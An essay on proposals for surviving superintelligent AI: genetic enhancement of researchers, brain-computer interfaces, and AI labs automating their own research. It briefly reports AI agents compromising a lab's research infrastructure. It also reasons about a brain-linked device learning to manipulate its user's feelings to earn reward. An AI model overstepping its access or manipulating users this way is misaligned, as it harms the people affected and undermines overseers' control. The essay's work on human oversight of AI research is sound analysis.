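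Yudkowsky and Soares oppose having AI solve alignment partly because nobody could tell whether its solution was safe. A government would have a similar problem with a solution from someone with an IQ of 205. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can usually follow other people's reasoning, and have some chance of telling who is kind and who is faintly sociopathic. But they chose alignment as the problem for enhanced people because present experts cannot judge proposed solutions to it, and a dishonest person is harder to catch if she is much cleverer than her examiners. In practice, ordinary people would be letting enhanced people decide, based on a judgment of their character.

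### Power in a few hands

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team" of engineered geniuses and accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be available to everyone. He argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that if only a few people have it, they can escape the rules that restrain everyone else, whereas if it empowers the majority, it also helps them enforce those rules. Even a widely available technology has first users, however. He acknowledges in part 2 that they might form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another, while the rest of society trusts them too much.

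Another commenter on *New cause area* warned that people who see others as genetically inferior have usually gone on to mistreat them. Benson-Tilsen answered that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would divide them from anyone else. That would be true if enhancement added seven IQ points, but the plan needs much larger gains. With a gain of 50 points, only about one ordinary person in 2,300 would score above the average enhanced child.

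### Would smarter people build dangerous AI sooner?

Many very clever people already work on making AI more capable, for money, status or interest, so having more clever people could mean more of this work. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in huge data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and can be done on an ordinary computer. Extra intelligence would speed up Blue research more, because Blue research depends more on hard ideas. Benson-Tilsen suggests that extra intelligence might help regulation much less, because regulation takes explanation, negotiation and time for people to change their minds.

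Alignment research might also gain less than AI research from making people smarter. An AI engineer can try many things and see which work, and a moderately clever newcomer can help. In alignment, according to the same list, researchers learn less from experiments, have to master earlier failures before they can contribute, and need more patience and humility. If so, the modest rise in intelligence across the population that is likely to come first would mostly help the people building AI, and only extreme gains would help alignment much.

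His main replies are in part 1. One is the reversal test, which he takes from Bostrom. The argument is that making people less intelligent would surely not reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it probably helps. The first premise is not obvious, because a population with no brilliant programmers might never build a superintelligence. If superintelligence is as deadly as Benson-Tilsen believes, that population would be safer in this respect. Part 2 gives a different answer to the test: laws and customs have adapted to people as they are and might not keep up with a sudden change.

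He also argues that good outcomes take more thought than bad ones. Curing a patient by surgery, for example, takes far more knowledge than cutting her open. Extra intelligence should therefore help more with making AI safe than with making it dangerous. The comparison is fair for a finished system, but the argument depends on enough of the people made smarter choosing the harder work of making AI safe.

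Finally, he expects smarter AI researchers to recognise the danger and stop. Researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were clearly smarter than them and understood AI better. A commenter on part 2 offered some evidence against this, noting that millions of people have IQs above 145 (estimates in the discussion ranged from one to 11 million), yet almost none of them are working to reduce the risk. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, is not. Some have presumably never looked into it. Others may have looked and disagreed, which would be evidence against either the danger itself or the idea that smarter people would recognise it.

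### The order in which technologies arrive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that even if people will eventually develop every technology they can, they can affect which comes first, and should try to delay the dangerous ones and hasten those that protect against them. He also distinguished risks that build up with every year people go without a defence, such as an asteroid strike, from the risk of creating superintelligence, which comes mainly from the transition itself. How well prepared people are for that transition therefore matters more than when it happens. Enhancement could then be worth having even if it brought superintelligence sooner, provided that people understood alignment better by the time it came.

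A hypothetical example shows what this depends on. Suppose dangerous AI is 30 years away, with 15 years needed for thinking and 15 for building chips and power stations. Solving alignment takes 40 years of thinking, so dangerous AI arrives ten years too early. If enhancement doubles the speed of thought, AI takes 22.5 years and alignment takes 20, so alignment is solved first. But if AI needed 30 years of thinking and no building, enhancement would bring it in 15 years, still before alignment was solved, and everyone would have less time to prepare.

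In Benson-Tilsen's terms, alignment might overtake Red research in this way but not Blue research. This is a problem for the plan, because a halt would mostly stop Red research. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips, heat and electricity use, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could ban Blue research completely. The halt would therefore leave in place the kind of AI research that enhanced people would speed up most.

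*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that superhuman intelligence modelled on the human brain would avoid the alignment problem altogether if it arrived before artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most mental work. This category includes engineered humans, brain implants and even rough software imitations of a brain. But arriving first would not be enough for an imitation that left out whatever makes people care about one another, because it would need aligning like any other AI.

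### A child chosen in 2027

Suppose a couple chooses an embryo by its intelligence score in early 2027. The child is born late that year and turns 25 in late 2052. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect an AI able to replace all of a leading AI company's programmers by around 2030, before she starts school. That AI could help build a superintelligence, though it would not be one itself.

She would also be late on slower forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that the median expert on its panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defines AGI as AI that is better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. She would be 22 for most of 2050. She might start early, as von Neumann did, but today's technology would put her about seven IQ points above her expected level, which would not make her a second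 von Neumann.

The plan needs a method that does not exist yet. One participant in the discussion under part 2 roughly guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong germline enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. If laboratories were ready between 2031 and 2036, and the first children were born a year later, they would turn 25 between 2057 and 2062. Ten years of work on alignment would take them to around 2070. Another participant thought that regulators would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy before allowing a second, more modified one, so the second could not start work for about 50 years.

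Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is no way to win a race, and that without a halt the enhanced researchers would come too late. Benson-Tilsen also puts a pause first, but he thinks the work is worthwhile even if AI may come soon. His *FAQ* supports this with a calculation. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already come, the chance of getting through n years without it is:

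0.95ⁿ

If the yearly risk of extinction is 5 per cent, humanity's chance of surviving is 12.9 per cent over 40 years and 7.7 per cent over 50. If enhanced people would make the world safe as soon as they were ready, having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the risk by about five percentage points. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent, the benefit would be about one point, which is still large when human survival is at stake.

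The calculation assumes that the enhanced people succeed and do no harm in the process. If they had a one-in-five chance of success, the five-point gain would shrink to one point. If their arrival doubled the yearly danger to 10 per cent during the last ten of the 40 years, the chance of getting through would fall to 7.5 per cent, slightly worse than waiting 50 years without them. A halt that cut the yearly danger from 5 per cent to 1 would have a far larger effect, raising the chance of reaching year 40 from 13 to 67 per cent.

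Benson-Tilsen answers that a pause without a plan for using it only postpones the danger, and that enhancement takes so long that people should start now. He also thinks that AGI may be decades away even without a pause. In the *FAQ* he argues that current models gained most of their skill by absorbing human work, and that they remain far behind people at learning from few examples and inventing good new concepts. He therefore objects to anyone being more than 80 per cent sure that AGI will come within 15 years, though he admits that short forecasts could be right. His explanation is also weaker for skills that models gain by training on problems with checkable answers, which he lists as a further source of progress.

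He suggests that a credible enhancement programme might help bring about a halt, though he expects the effect to be small. AI companies promise cures and abundance, and they would find it harder to justify the risk if brilliant people were about to provide the same things. A critic of *New cause area* doubted that the effect exists, because companies expect AGI to be cheaper, easier to control and available much sooner than any genius.

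### Faster routes for adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the 20 or 25 years of waiting for a child to grow up. It would also fit Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions for trust. Adults can consent, they have a record of how they treat other people, and doctors could raise their abilities in stages.

One possibility is gene editing, in which doctors would change many variants in living brain cells to the forms associated with higher IQ. In his survey, Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic ceiling at two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. A researcher already four standard deviations above the mean might then reach his target of seven, but she might gain less than other people because she probably has many of the favourable variants already. As in embryos, the editing tools can damage DNA, and they are also hard to get past the barrier that protects the brain from substances in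 the blood. Many of the relevant genes also act during childhood and are inactive by adulthood.

Other ideas in the survey include chemical signals that might restore a childlike capacity to learn, and transplants of more than 100 million new brain cells. Benson-Tilsen has not looked closely enough at the first to know whether it makes sense. The second would require risky surgery, and the new cells might not connect usefully with the old ones.

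Benson-Tilsen doubts that any of these would be quicker than starting with embryos. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying people who already exist, whereas a researcher testing a new brain treatment might wait a year for a result from one volunteer. Even then, the volunteer's test scores might have risen only because she had practised. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but nobody has a good measure of whether it would help a person solve a philosophical problem. Benson-Tilsen expects the trial and error to take decades without a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He writes that he would probably join such a programme if one existed.

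He also doubts that brain implants would make people better at hard conceptual problems. Current devices provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a large effect would take more than a million. In his survey, he is more hopeful about implants that link parts of one brain, or two people's brains, than about those that link a brain to a computer, because nobody knows how to write software that would do useful thinking for neurons.

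## The proposal to connect brains directly to AI

Some of the best-known people in the AI industry are far more hopeful about brain-computer interfaces than Benson-Tilsen is. Elon Musk runs an AI company and co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and co-founded Merge Labs to develop another kind of interface. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked on AI at Google since 2012, advises a third company, Subsense. All three men think people should merge with AI and share in its growing power.

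### The case for a merger

People exchange information with machines slowly. To get an AI's help, they have to put a question into words, type or speak it, and read the answer. Kurzweil wants to merge the smartphone with the brain because, according to Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026), he regards external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. OpenAI gave a similar reason for investing in Merge Labs, arguing that technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent" (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026).

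In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, Pugnet (2026) argues that AI keeps getting more capable, but people still steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks, and their ability to understand and govern it does not grow to match. Pugnet calls this "the bandwidth problem", bandwidth being the amount of information a channel can carry each second.

Musk presents a direct link between brains and AI as protection, meant to help people keep pace with superintelligent systems that might one day go wrong (Olson, 2026, *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*). His long-term goal is "human/AI symbiosis", which he calls "species-level important" (BBC Science Focus, *Your brain may not be private for much longer*).

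In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argues for a merger on grounds other than speed. He reasons that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be. He would rather have a single team whose members all care about one another, and he calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He writes that it could involve electrodes in the brain or simply a close friendship with a chatbot.

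### Results in patients and plans for everyone else

Neuralink implanted its first device in January 2024 and has had more than 30 participants. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. The implant is still experimental, and the company has not announced how many people will take part or for how long, Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

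Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects Neuralink's own results. Some paralysed participants steer a cursor about as fast as a non-disabled person using a mouse. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. In the first participant, the electrode threads pulled back from their original position. Neuralink changed its methods, and reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 people and no serious harm caused by the device. Outside researchers have not confirmed these figures.

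Neuralink has also gathered more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings. It adapted a cursor decoder from one participant to another while keeping 99 per cent of the network's settings fixed, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. If this works widely, new users will need less time to set up their implants.

All of this helps people with paralysis use computers again. Neuralink's plans for healthy people are much less advanced. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that the company intends to start giving them implants by 2030, so that they can communicate with chatbots faster than by speaking. According to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026), only about a hundred people worldwide have received implanted interfaces in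 clinical trials, and all of them accepted the risks of brain surgery because they were ill or injured.

Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million, hopes to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the company's scientists say they would use ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into the brain, whereas today's implants read only the few millimetres around them. Ultrasound detects neurons poorly by itself, so Merge would add proteins to the neurons to make their activity easier to detect. That would presumably require gene therapy. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and making a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain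 chips'*, citing *Nature*, estimates that it will take decades. Merge will begin with patients, but eventually wants as many people as possible to use the technology.

Other companies are also at an early stage. Bridge Neurotech wants to read the brain through the intact skull with a wearable device, and is recruiting for its first human study. The device uses ultrasound to measure blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond, which is a handicap for a link meant to be faster than typing. Subsense is developing magnetic nanoparticles that a user would inhale through the nose and control with a special cap. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reports that the company has tested parts of the technology on mice and hopes to begin human trials as soon as 2027. The cap it showed in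 September 2026 was a non-working mock-up.

*Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an October 2026 report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, uses "augmentation" for abilities beyond the normal human range. It found that no interface on the market had robustly shown such an ability in real conditions, regardless of advertising claims. Neuralink's fastest cursor user is not a counterexample, because his implant is not on sale and slightly outperforming the average mouse user on a test is within the normal range. The finding matters to people such as Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence and, Olson reports, wants to delay having children until such technology can raise their intelligence.

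### Counting the bits

Measured in bits, each a single halving of the possibilities, the rates look like this:

| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Moving a cursor with one recent implant | 2.9 |
| Moving a cursor with a mouse | 8–10 |
| Moving a cursor with a Neuralink implant (fastest reported user) | More than 10 |
| Human behaviour in general | About 10 |
| Speech | About 39 |

Comparing these rates directly is misleading because they come from different kinds of measurement. In a typical cursor test, a person must hit the square that lights up in a grid. The usual formula counts a correct hit among N squares as log₂(N − 1) bits, and subtracts a hit for each mistake. Someone who hits one square a second scores 10 bits a second with 1,025 squares but 5.1 with 36, so results from different grids are hard to compare. The person also doesn't choose the target, so the test measures how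 well she steers the cursor rather than how fast she decides.

The figure for speech comes from Coupé and colleagues, who compared 17 languages in 2019. They multiplied the number of syllables people speak each second by the information in each syllable, given the one before it. People speak more slowly in languages whose syllables carry more information, so the rates all came out near 39 bits a second. But listeners can also use the wider context to predict the next word, which reduces the information each syllable adds. By a common estimate, English text carries about one bit per character once the reader knows the context. At that rate, a person who speaks 150 words a minute, at six characters a word including the space, produces only 15 bits a second. By the same measure, T15's speech implant produces 5.6 bits a second at 56 words a minute, and typing with a Neuralink implant produces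 4 at 40 words a minute. A healthy person would therefore communicate more slowly with either device than by speaking.

Zheng and Meister (2025) estimated the rate for many activities, including typing, video games and memory contests, and found that most came to about 10 bits a second. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at about that rate even with an implant, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

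Some neuroscientists object that this leaves out most of what the brain does. A pianist adjusts many muscles continuously, and her brain handles far more information than her choice of notes suggests. But the rate of deliberate choices matters more for the argument about AI, because people direct a machine by choosing. Memory contests are evidence against the idea that fingers and tongues limit this rate and that the mind could choose faster through a direct link. Competitors mostly need to look and remember, yet the fastest take around 13 seconds to memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards. That order holds about 226 bits, so they take in only about 17 bits a second.

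At 10 bits a second, a person's decisions over eight hours come to 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. A modest internet connection of 10 megabits a second could send that in about 0.03 seconds. If a brain link carried a million bits a second, nearly all of them would have to be something other than the user's decisions, such as raw brain activity or data from the machine.

### Why a faster link may not widen a person's choices

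If a tenant spends 20 minutes considering a landlord's offer of money to move out and five minutes typing her answer, a link that sent the answer instantly would save a fifth of her time. The link would help T15 far more, because he knows what he wants to say and mainly lacks a fast way to say it. A computer doesn't need a connection to anyone's brain to do the clerical work that filled Licklider's days.

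A person who uses AI to explore more options also has to compare them. If an AI draws up 100 plans for the tenant, there are 4,950 possible pairs. A direct link could deliver all the plans to her at once, but she would still have to think about each. She would probably ask the AI to narrow them down to three and then pick one. By Ashby's measure, choosing one plan from 100 takes about 6.6 bits of selection. The AI would do 5.1 bits and the tenant 1.6. If the AI began with a million plans, its share would rise to 18.3 bits and hers would still be 1.6. Her final choice might be the most important one, but she would be choosing among options the AI had selected.

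Pugnet hopes that interfaces will eventually increase the bandwidth of the mind itself, which would answer this objection. A device that let someone hold 20 considerations in mind at once might let her weigh more of them. The figure of 10 bits a second describes unaided brains, so it does not rule this out.

It is unclear whether present devices lead in that direction. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoring abilities and creating new ones "live on a continuum". But *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's website, compares a speech implant like T15's to repairing "a broken wire between intention and action". In a healthy person that link already works, so to improve her thinking, engineers would need to connect to brain processes they understand much less well.

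### Being connected and being in control

Connecting people's brains to AI would not by itself give them a share in its power, as the proposal supposes. Anyone with a phone can already connect to a powerful AI, and this gives them no say over its aims, its training or what it does for other people. Those decisions belong to the company that owns the AI and to any government that regulates the company, and a faster connection would not change that.

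The user might also lose control of her own part in the work. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 actions an hour and she needs a minute to judge each one. She can check 60, or 0.6 per cent. If a brain link doubled her speed, she could check 1.2 per cent and would have to approve or reject the rest without understanding them. Many writers let autocomplete influence what they write even though they could read each suggestion on a screen. If a suggestion arrived directly in the brain, a user might not know that it came from outside. If she insisted on understanding every action, she could lose out to competitors who let the AI work alone.

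Altman's argument about conflict has a different problem, which is that a team whose members care about one another needs an AI that cares about people, and connecting an AI to human brains doesn't make it care. If engineers could build an AI that did, they would have solved much of alignment, and there would be less reason to fear conflict with it. If they couldn't, a merger would give a hostile or indifferent system direct access to human brains. Someone might still want to merge with a friendly AI to avoid being a spectator, but that is a reason to merge after solving alignment and doesn't help solve it.

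Altman also gives evidence that closer contact with software can weaken people's control over their own behavior. He counts phones and social media as the start of the merger, and writes that phones "control us and tell us what to do when". He found the algorithms very hard to resist, and was badly addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. A direct brain connection might be harder to get away from than a phone, which can be left in another room.

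### A link that writes to the brain

T15's implant only reads signals. A two-way merger would also send signals into the brain. Doctors already do this with deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes deliver small currents to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Newer versions read a brain rhythm linked to the symptoms and adjust the current within milliseconds. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* points out that similar systems for depression already alter circuits involved in mood, and claims that there is no practical barrier to going from this to "nudging" people's decisions.

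That claim goes too far, because nobody knows how to implant a political opinion in a person's brain. According to The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026), researchers at Stanford University have used lasers and AI to make a mouse hallucinate a particular sight, but the university's 2026 review of emerging technology stresses that scientists understand the circuits in only a few areas of the brain.

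Manipulation might not need that much precision, however. A device that made a user feel slightly better whenever she agreed with it could influence her even if its makers didn't know how the brain stores opinions. The makers might not intend to influence her, either. Suppose software measures how uneasy she is about a plan and learns to reduce her unease. It could improve the plan, or it could stimulate her brain until the plan bothered her less. If the software received the same reward for both, it would learn whichever was easier.

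If a device alters a person's brain, she then judges the device with that altered brain, much like someone on a stimulant. Unlike a pill, the device could also adjust itself to her reactions. BCI SONICS (2026), a company in Shanghai, plans a "Read–AI–Write" system that would decode brain activity, change the stimulation and measure the response. It is intended first for treating pain, where continual adjustment could be valuable because a patient's needs change through the day. The design would be much harder to trust if it acted on the circuits she uses to decide what she wants.

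*Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that regulators approve a safe range of settings for each device and require a clinical review if the software goes outside it. Makers would also store earlier versions of the software so that doctors could go back to one that worked. These are sensible protections against injury and gradual drift, but they would not detect stimulation that stayed within the safe range and favoured the maker's products or preferred candidate.

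### Could a closer link teach AI what people want?

Pugnet distinguishes "alignment-by-control", which restrains a machine from outside, from "alignment-by-integration", which couples it to human values and intentions. He expects control to work for a few years at most. With integration, AI could learn what people want directly from brain signals, whereas today's systems have to infer it from text and other things people produce.

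This argument has some merit. People often approve a draft because they are tired of correcting it, and their approval hides their reluctance. An AI that detected the reluctance could ask a question before sending the letter. A speech implant that detected its user's surprise at "coffee" might offer "Corrie" before he complained.

But a person's first reaction can differ from what they want after thinking it over. The tenant may feel afraid when she makes the right decision and relieved when she gives in. Writing down her reasons gives her time to work out what she thinks. A link that acted on her first impulse would skip this step. And it would still have to guess what she meant, from her neural signals instead of her words.

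An AI could understand a person's aims perfectly and still not pursue them. It could even use that knowledge against her, as a swindler does with his victim. If brain signals improved training, researchers could collect them from paid volunteers, and the rest of the population would not need to connect their brains to AI.

### Private thoughts and the companies that hold them

Until now, biology has kept thoughts private without help from the law. If others could observe people's thoughts, some people would start censoring their own thinking. Moens reports in *Neural privacy* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned that governments could misuse neurotechnology, with consequences including arbitrary detention. Companies already sell headsets that claim to track stress, sleep and focus. The Neurorights Foundation examined the privacy policies of 30 firms in this market and found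 that most set no limits on how the firms could use customers' brain data. Chile has protected brain activity in its constitution since 2021, and California, Colorado and Montana have laws on neural data.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests two ways to limit what a device reveals. The implant or a nearby unit could decode brain signals, so that only finished commands leave it, and commercial devices could be restricted to brain areas that control movement unless the patient agrees to more. Both measures suit a speech implant but conflict with merging brains with AI. Norman wants to reach all of a person's experience, because reading one area "doesn't get you there". A device that did this would have access to the brain activity these measures would keep private.

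Such an implant could also be hacked. Many medical implants use wireless links and accept software updates, so an attacker could steal recordings of brain activity or change the stimulation, which security researchers call "brainjacking". Encryption and local decoding reduce the risk, but a permanent connection to an AI in a distant data centre would increase it.

The user would depend on the supplier even if nobody attacked the device. When the American company Second Sight gave up its retinal implants around 2020, several hundred blind people were left with unsupported devices in their eyes. A company that supplied part of someone's thinking could also raise the price or replace the AI model with one that gave different advice. RAND therefore recommends lifecycle accountability, which would keep someone responsible for a device as long as it is in use. It lists lifecycle accountability,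 neural data and coercion in competitive settings among the problems that no current set of rules handles well.

### Refusing the device, or having it removed

RAND recommends that governments protect the right to refuse an interface. Governments could forbid employers to require one, but they would find it harder to help a self-employed translator whose clients preferred faster, connected rivals. She would face the same pressure as a student whose classmates take stimulants, except that she might need brain surgery to keep up. Musk's argument that unconnected people will fall behind adds to that pressure. RAND also wants governments to address unequal access before the people who can afford a device gain a lasting lead.

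RAND's report advises regulators to focus on how people use a device rather than whether it counts as augmentation. The same headset could help a paralysed woman write to her family and also let a warehouse manager monitor his workers' attention. Health regulators could not oversee both uses alone, so the report recommends coordinating them with the authorities for data, consumer protection, employment and defence.

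RAND also recommends promoting reversibility, and non-surgical methods are not always easier to reverse. A surgeon can remove electrodes, though the operation carries its own risks. Anyone can take off a cap, but switching off a headset would not remove nanoparticles from the brain or undo gene therapy that had changed its neurons. RAND's advice would favour designs in which every part can be removed. Even after removal, someone who had relied on the AI for ten years would lack the skills she had stopped practising.

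## AI research laboratories, where assistance is turning into delegation

Engineers at AI companies work with AI for much of the day, and their work shows how the division of labour can change. They use ordinary screens; no healthy person yet does a job through a brain implant. Until about 2023, programmers at Anthropic typed their own code. They then began asking chatbots for short pieces, which they copied into their files. From 2025 they used agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit and run code themselves. By 2026 an agent could work for hours and hand parts of the job to other agents, while the engineer directed and reviewed the work.

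### How much of the code Claude writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Merged code is code added to the shared code that a company's products and experiments run on. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent. Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson put it at 70 to 90 per cent in January 2026. The May figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines come from other software rather than from people.

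The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not always better. Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

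Counting lines of code shows how much of the typing Claude has taken over. Someone who types none of the code can still design it, so the count doesn't show who decided what the code should do or whether anyone understood it.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to answering that question. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent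 of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so collaboration still accounted for roughly two thirds.

Whether "leading" amounts to delegation depends on how people supervise the AI. An engineer might tell Claude to find out why some training runs keep crashing. If she follows the evidence and is convinced that Claude has found the cause, she is still judging the result. She has delegated the diagnosis if she accepts the fix because the crashes have stopped. Both cases could count as AL4.

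Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. This is a practical way to rate so much work, but it means Claude was assessing Claude's contribution. Written records can also miss decisions that researchers made in conversation. And a scale with steps can make a modest improvement look like a big jump. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a slightly better model could have raised a large number of them to AL4 by August.

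Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the ratings. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes third-party validation only as something the company has proposed. More broadly, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

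### Eight times the code, twice the progress

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, has examined how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which is a separate matter from who leads the work. It spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The central estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that the models are getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including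 other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

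Outsiders cannot check most of this either, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that the removed details could help other companies go faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His reason is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors.

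Employees report a much larger effect than the tests measured. In informal polls in October 2026, they estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that the company counted one missing answer as a "no".

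Simple arithmetic can reconcile a large gain in coding with a much smaller gain overall. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding and running experiments took 80 per cent of a researcher's time and AI made them eight times faster, the work as a whole would go 3.3 times faster. Even if coding and experiments took no time, the work would go only five times faster, because the other 20 per cent would take as long as before. With the eightfold speedup, that remainder, which includes choosing problems and deciding which results to believe, would fill two thirds of the researcher's working day.

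Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used economic models to estimate how an eightfold increase in code affects a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). In every model, output more than doubles if each line is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with him, and the assumption about quality is easy to doubt.

As long as people do the remaining part of AI research, they limit how fast it can go. If AI took over that part too, this limit would disappear, and Good's intelligence explosion would become a practical possibility.

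### The work that still needs people

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day they worked themselves. The company wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

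The intern often needs help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure is rough because an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It also counts a task the same way whether the person answered a quick question or rescued the whole project.

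OpenAI adds that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the text its agents produced. But a model could have a large influence on the researchers' plans without writing much about them, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

Agents have needed much less help on at least one research project. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.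 They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could measure their progress at each step. Many research questions have no such score, and someone has to decide whether a finding is convincing. Anthropic's result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Another of Anthropic's tests looked at the small decisions that make up most research. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only what had happened before that point, and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for that of April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did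 better only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a researcher who always took the newer model's advice would improve on her own choice about 42 per cent of the time. Following the advice would usually help only when she was going wrong, and she would have to recognise those moments herself.

People can also still pause or restrict AI research. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra, and the computing power assigned to experiments on models of that class fell by a further 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed, so total use hardly changed.

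### Less time for each change

Software companies normally have a second engineer read a change before it is merged. She looks for mistakes and learns what the code does, so that at least two people understand it. When agents write more code, she has more to read. If a team produced twice as many changes and the hours available for review stayed fixed, a change that once got half an hour of review would get 15 minutes. With an eightfold increase, like the one in lines of code at Anthropic, it would get less than four minutes.

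An engineer who writes less code has more time to review it. Suppose she used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and five reviewing it. If agents cut the writing to five hours, she could review for 20, four times as long as before. That would be more than enough time to review twice as much code, but only half of what she would need for eight times as much. Her job would also change from mostly writing to mostly reviewing, and she might be less attentive by the fifteenth hour of review.

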